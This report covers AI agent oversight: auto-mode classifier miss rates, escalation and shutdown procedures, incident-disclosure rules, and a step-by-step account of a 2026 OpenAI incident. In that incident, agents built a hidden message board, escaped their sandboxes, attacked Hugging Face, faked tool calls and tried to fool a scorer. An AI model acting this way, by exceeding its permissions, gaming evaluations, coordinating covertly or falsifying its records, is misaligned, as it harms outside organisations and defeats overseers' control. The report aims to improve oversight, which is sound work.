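Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to Learn Anthropic's *measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and interrupting when necessary, which works only while somebody is at the screen. Stretches of unattended work in the study lasted only a little over 45 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile.

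### Automatic reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, so that a model handles most approval prompts. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project without a check. Shell commands, web requests and new subagents go to a classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If the first judgment is to block, the classifier runs again, this time with reasoning, before the final decision.

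The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. The classifier also checks the parent agent's brief before each subagent starts, because the brief looks like a user request inside the subagent and a later check might mistake it for the user's permission.

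The classifier's miss rate for dangerous actions depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reports several results, including one from attacks that the AI safety company Apollo Research designed. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder test from outside Anthropic.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| The 1,053 commands that the paid testers saw | 11% |
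| 52 real cases in which Claude did more than its user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |
| 128 ambiguous requests to manage software and servers | 81% |

With only 52 real cases, the true rate of that kind of mistake could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from requests chosen to be unclear, where careful people might disagree about the right answer. It also reflects a gap in the design, because many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which auto mode never sends to the classifier.

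In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, so it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

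The classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions. When it blocks something, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands over to the user, or ends the process if it is running without a screen. If the 0.4% applied to every action in the overnight port, there would be about five false blocks:

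1,200 × 0.004 = 4.8

At that rate, a session of 5,000 actions would reach the limit of 20 through false blocks alone, so a limit designed for an afternoon's work may be too low for a session lasting several days.

### Decisions that should still reach a person

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, an engineer built a similar division of work before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how a small model approved about 90% of actions as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The rule for what counts as sensitive should cover at least five kinds of decision:

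- The agent wants to do something that nobody can undo, such as publishing a package or deleting the only copy of a file.
- It needs wider permissions. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode stopped it.
- It wants to spend more than a sum that the user set in advance.
- It wants to contact someone outside the project, including by submitting a form on a website.
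- It wants to change the task. If the agent decides that the Rust program should round differently from the Python one, it is no longer doing a straightforward port.

Software should recognise as many of these as possible without asking the agent. A spending limit or a list of approved recipients works even when the agent misjudges what it is doing, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it expected another confirmation page. Changes of scope are harder to detect with fixed rules, so a monitor has to look for them.

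The programmer also needs enough information to answer the agent's request. "May I add a currency library from an outside source? Without it, I'll have to write about 300 lines of code" is more useful to her than "Allow this command?" If she is asleep, the harness should never treat her silence as approval. It should hold the action and let the agent work on something else.

### Reviewing a session that is hours old

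Suppose the agent in the overnight port has changed the project's settings so that the project runs the agent's edited copies of the tests. A monitor pauses the session at 3 a.m., after about 1,080 actions, and the programmer sees the alert on her phone. She can't read all those actions before deciding what to do. She needs a much shorter record that depends as little as possible on what the agent says about itself.

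| What she needs | Where it should come from | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction and any later changes | Her own messages in the session log, word for word | She told the agent not to touch the tests |
| A short summary with links to the log | A model can write it, but each statement leads to the actions behind it | All tests pass, but only since the settings changed |
| Changes to files | A comparison with the last checkpoint she trusts | The original tests are intact, and there are six edited copies |
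| Outside effects | Records kept by the proxy and the services the agent contacted | The agent saved code to the Git server four times |
| Open subtasks | The session log and the list of running processes | One subagent is still working, and a test server is running |

If the agent had reported that all the tests passed, that would have been true of the copies, but the links let the programmer see which tests it ran. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself only as a claim and keeping the receiving system's logs where the agent can't reach them.

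Somebody also has to decide whether the agent keeps running while a reviewer investigates an alert. For the most severe alerts at OpenAI, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. They therefore don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run. Without such a rule, people who see a warning can decide to let the work go on, as OpenAI staff did on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But the agent still keeps working while staff investigate, so pausing first is safer wherever a pause would only cause a delay.

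### How to stop a session

Killing an agent's harness prevents that harness from calling the model again, but a command it has already started may keep running, along with background programs and subagents. The agent's credentials still work. A hosted service may also treat the killed harness as a crash and start a new one from the session log. Anthropic designed Managed Agents to restart crashed harnesses this way.

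A full stop therefore takes several steps:

1. Halt new actions. The programmer marks the session as stopped in a place that every harness has to check, so that a replacement can't continue it. The service that runs the model should refuse further calls too.
2. Stop subagents and background processes. The session log should identify the subagents, and the sandbox can list its running programs. Freezing a whole virtual machine stops everything inside it and keeps the contents of its memory. The programmer also has to look for work that the agent started elsewhere, such as a build on the Git server or a helper that wakes up every hour.
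3. Revoke credentials. These include any that the agent found or created, as well as browser logins.
4. Preserve the log and the sandbox. She copies the disk and memory, and turns off any automatic clean-up that would delete them.
5. Check outside effects. She compares the session log with the records of the services it contacted, and allows time for requests still in transit, like the delayed LinkedIn announcement that Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated.
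6. Resume, roll back or abandon the work.

Halting the agent comes before revoking its credentials because an agent that loses access may look for another way in. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other access tokens. But if the agent is doing serious damage, several people should carry out the first three steps at the same time.

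In the port, the programmer could keep the Rust code, delete the edited tests, restore the settings and let the agent continue with a clearer instruction. She would roll back if the agent had changed the code to suit the edited tests and she couldn't separate the good changes from the bad. If the remaining tests proved impossible to pass, she would abandon the task.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, covers restarting an agent that a company has stopped during training or testing. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that companies should first confirm that monitors, logging, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work, and restart only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk. The agencies also want shutdown policies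 for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Without such a policy, an agent could keep working for hours after its monitor crashed. The technology site iXBT notes that companies should also revoke credentials and look for the root cause of an incident, instead of only repairing the flaw that the agent used.

#### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has automated the first step. In a September letter, it told members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", and on 9 November it announced a system called Control Room, which it already uses across its research infrastructure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains that every job, such as an evaluation or a training experiment, gets an identifier. When a job requests more text from a model, the server running the model checks with Control Room whether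 that job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, the server rejects the request.

OpenAI says the halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay occurs because servers briefly reuse earlier permissions to avoid overloading Control Room with checks. At the pace of the overnight port, the agent could take one or two more actions in that time. OpenAI has also connected its monitors to Control Room, and they may stop a job without waiting for a person, depending on how serious the problem is.

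This is much better than killing a harness, because a new harness can't get text from the model under the stopped identifier. But Control Room stops only the model, so someone still has to deal with credentials, outside effects and any programs the model has already started. If an agent had launched another session as a separate job, that job would presumably have its own identifier and need its own stop order.

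Congress may require such systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which lawmakers proposed after the Hugging Face attack, would let US officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools*. The bill was still pending in the House of Representatives in September.

### Letting the agent give up

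Sometimes a person has to stop a session only because the agent had no acceptable way to stop by itself. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to port a program and make the tests pass, but six tests need a library that the sandbox blocks. The agent can keep trying, alter the tests or look for a way around the block. She wants none of these, but her instruction doesn't mention any other way to finish.

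The person assigning the task can give the agent permission to stop in one sentence: "If you can't make a test pass within these limits, leave it failing and tell me why." The harness should also have a tool that ends the session with a report, because an agent may try to give up and have no way to do so. This happened to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 before it broke into other organizations' systems.

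The agent's report should describe what it tried, which limit stopped it and what it would need to continue. The programmer can then approve the library or accept that the six tests will fail. She can also check whether the agent gave up too easily, since the session log shows how many approaches it actually tried. Whoever scores the agent's work has to accept such a report as a legitimate result. If they always count an honest "this can't be done" as a failure and an undetected workaround as a success, training on those scores will teach the agent to prefer the workaround.

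Some harm will still be discovered late. If the agent finished its work weeks ago, the steps for stopping it won't help, and the people affected may not know that anything happened.

### Late discovery and notification

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

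Better monitoring could have shortened only the first of these delays. The second depended on how quickly people investigated and decided whom to tell. Anthropic took nine days to tell the police in Philadelphia after it found the false police tip. A company can often send a short warning before it fully understands what happened, and correct the details later.

If a warning comes late, the affected organization may no longer have the evidence. An agency that deletes its access logs after 60 days can't use them to check the company's account of events if the notice arrives on day 84. TechRadar recommends keeping such logs for longer, though many small organizations will never have planned for an AI company's test to reach them.

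#### How binding the American demand is

On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. In the full statement, published by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the officials call notification and remediation "not optional" and a "critical national security obligation". They also expect companies to cooperate with law enforcement and help the affected organizations prevent a repeat.

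The officials cited no statute and named no penalty. They mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, but did not claim it made the demand enforceable. The demand is therefore best read as strong political pressure, which may still matter to companies that need the government's goodwill. In voluntary guidance dated 16 October, the agencies also ask companies to notify affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public. Existing duties, such as those to report certain cyber incidents, still apply.

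Officials may be able to use older laws. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suggested in September that the agency's power to act against companies that hide data breaches could also cover AI developers. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* identifies the likely basis as Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company might break it by overstating its safeguards. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate enforcement.

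It is unclear how well these laws fit. Legal experts warn that lawmakers did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Data breach laws also seem a poor match for the false police tip, because the agent sent information to the police rather than taking any.

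The federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in The National Law Review, lists unauthorized payments and unauthorized contact with outsiders as examples. If an attacker's planted instructions caused the same payment, the agencies would treat it as instructed, and therefore not primarily as a control incident. This distinction helps engineers find the cause, but it leaves a gap because the person who lost the money needs to know in either case.

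Companies also have reasons to disclose as little as they can. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report shows what failed and when the company knew, which helps prevent further incidents but is equally useful to someone suing the company over the incident. OpenAI declined a request from members of Congress for the log of the Hugging Face attack. An affected organization needs much less than a full log, but it does need the times, accounts and network addresses involved, and a list of what the agent did, to find the same events in its own records.

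## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026, step by step

OpenAI has not released its full log of the Hugging Face attack, but two published accounts let readers follow it almost hour by hour. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information.

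The agents worked in containers, most of which had no direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package proxy that OpenAI ran on a server in its own network. Many agents used the same Artifactory login.

### The first notes

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't reach them. OpenAI had made the task impossible unintentionally. The agent kept trying, failed to reach the internet through the package server, and accidentally left a file on that server. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

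By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own, and the collection became a message board. The agents could build it with the login OpenAI had given them, so they didn't have to break anything. The safeguard at this stage, the isolation of each container, gave no warning because no agent had entered another's container.

On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stopped the runs or closed the board. It now acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

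### An alert, an outage and a repair

The next warning came on 26 June, when agents gained administrator rights over the package server during ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the evaluation without its usual filters for dangerous cyber work.

The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and OpenAI does not explain why. The alert may have looked normal because a test of hacking skill is bound to set off some security alerts, but OpenAI's own network was not the agents' assigned target.

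The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorized account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early the next day. OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the routes the agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

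According to OpenAI, responders had identified the board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server and fixed the flaw behind the compromise. But the board had worked since May without that flaw.

### A memory that outlasted each session

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone. Each had its own container and context, and lost both when its session ended. But all the containers fetched software from the same server, so an agent could leave a note there for any other agent to find. The note remained after that agent's session ended, until somebody cleared the server. The server therefore gave otherwise separate sessions a shared memory, which nobody at OpenAI had designed and no single session log contained.

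An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas on the July board. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings. The new agent went on to issue roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

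The board also helped agents that lost their memory partway through a session. Containers sometimes reset and wiped an agent's recent work, and agents apparently began saving copies of their notes to the board in case this happened. One agent found messages that it had written but didn't remember sending.

When OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, it erased every message but left the conditions that had produced the board. Agents still had the minimal permissions needed to install packages, which also let them create folders. ExploitGym still contained tasks that no model had ever solved. The main model had also trained during the weeks when the first board was available, and OpenAI believes this training reinforced its tendency to improvise such channels.

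The earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again by 00:06 on 8 July, and by 16:01 that day they were leaving each other messages again, using folder names instead of files. If the people who rebuilt the server had understood the board, they could have given each run a separate package store, or made the shared one read-only, before restarting the evaluations.

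### From the second board to Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. About 1,200 of them found the main board, and from 8 to 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, submitting those answers would have earned the agents a perfect score. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second model would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent the following days trying to fool it, and they went to Hugging Face partly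 to look for information about it.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them to the board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server returns confidential data to an agent for the first time |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a Hugging Face production server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish |
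| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |

About 700 agents took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began joined it. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one of them, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

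OpenAI's main safeguard was the block on outgoing network traffic. On 9 July it blocked a connection from an agent that had broken out of its container, but the agent then found a way through the package server. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, so there is no sign that anyone followed up the blocked connection. All eleven of the main coordinators that the investigators identified had stopped by early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably killed a large group of agents at once, but nobody has reported deciding to stop them.

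### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about a separate problem, agents breaking into OpenAI's infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model. Earlier agents had left keys and code in the package server's cache, along with notes about the server. The agents on the different model recovered the keys and code and used them to get administrator access to the server again.

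Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine that hosted the package server. Three minutes before the shutdown began, the agents solved one of the evaluation's challenges as intended.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, and the companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

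### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

The evidence on impossible tasks is strong. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others:

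(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. However, ExploitGym's creators estimate that around 30% to 40% of tasks can't be completed using the intended vulnerability, which is more than the share no model has solved. Both figures could be right if models sometimes solved tasks without using that vulnerability.

OpenAI found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to test the limits of its sandbox and end up on the board. Training had also rewarded such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. The more serious forms of unauthorized communication between agents rose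 sharply, though its overall frequency did not rise much.

Given these findings, it is hard to call the behaviour "rare", although the word may fit the amount of damage. The first board grew out of ordinary training tasks, and several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise boards since at least May.

### Where the investigators differ

OpenAI describes agents that cheated by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked. They had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% were mainly looking for the scorer, and about 30% were looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap. If the labels are right, restricting access to the answers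 would not have been enough. Many agents already had an answer and were looking for a way to get it accepted.

The accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command or result differed from what had happened. These cases were small tests, and the preparation for them was visible earlier in the transcripts, but a reviewer who read only the faked part would have been misled.

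The investigators report that many agents gave up their own chances of success for the group. Some ran experiments that were likely to end their sessions, occasionally after other agents pressed them to keep a promise. The agents generally knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

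One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The veto was sensible, but the agents had no authority over each other, and the attack continued. Only three to six agents considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the text because there was far too much for three people. The same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making mistakes and describing agents too charitably, and they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

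### Would the production safeguards have worked?

OpenAI argues that the guardrails it uses in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe." It offers three kinds of evidence, all gathered after the incident.

OpenAI's cyber filters would have flagged the models' ExploitGym output. But ExploitGym asks for attacks on software, so the filters would presumably also flag an agent that followed the rules. OpenAI had switched them off because they would have prevented the evaluation from running. The filters' ability to flag this output is somewhat reassuring about customer use, where they are on, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have distinguished the misbehaving agents from the rest.

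In preliminary experiments, Codex's instructions and harness cut the rate at which models compromised systems outside their scope by more than 99%. This large reduction concerns prevention rather than detection. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained. Seven agents could not have run the same campaign, but it took only one to find the credentials and post them where all the others could use them.

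The best evidence is OpenAI's finding that auto-review, a second model that checks tool calls in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flagged harmless actions. Auto-review also checks only calls that need elevated permissions, and posting to the board needed none, so it could well have missed the board as it grew. Faked tool calls might also have gotten past it, unless it had caught the agents preparing them.

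Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, though they think the cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a later review by METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

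The claim is probably true in the sense that some production safeguard would have raised an alarm. But on 27 June OpenAI already had an accurate alarm, and the run continued even though responders understood what the agents were doing. Another alert would have helped only if the person who received it had been more willing to stop the evaluation.

### OpenAI's plan of action

The plan that OpenAI published in August deals with most of these failures, though not all of them.

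| What went wrong | What OpenAI is changing |
|---|---|
| The package server connected agents to the internet and to each other | It has removed Artifactory from the research environment. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific work |
| Agents got past the network block through one service | Virtual machines for high-risk code, with separate network controls on the sandbox and on the cluster around it |
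| Staff saw the board but let the run continue | Fixed triggers for escalation, which include unauthorized coordination between runs, and clear authority to pause work |
| Training rewarded probing and improvised messages | Rewards that discourage such behaviour, thresholds for intervening in a training run, and training agents to resist messages from unverified channels |
| Many tasks were impossible | The plan lists no specific measure |

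OpenAI is widening its monitoring and building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert. That could have helped on 19 July, when the agents had more than five hours to work after the first alert.

The last row of the table is the plan's weakest point. OpenAI itself connects the impossible tasks to the board. It could remove the tasks that no model has solved, or let agents report, without losing credit, that they can't finish a task. Either change would leave fewer agents with a reason to look for a way out, though neither would make a sandbox safer.

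### The September incident and pause

The new arrangements soon faced a real test. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It was OpenAI's second pause in three months. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. That is probably a misprint, since OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause to its end on 1 October.)

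This time, before restarting anything, OpenAI searched for other ways out by having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which they used to leave their sandboxes, get into other systems and go online. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also exchanged messages, more than two months after OpenAI had shut down the second board.

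OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during training. It says the tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. A route that takes more effort could still exist, and the July agents had worked for days.

The pause has ended, but OpenAI is still reviewing what its agents did before it. The Straits Times reports that by late October the company had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected to its agents.
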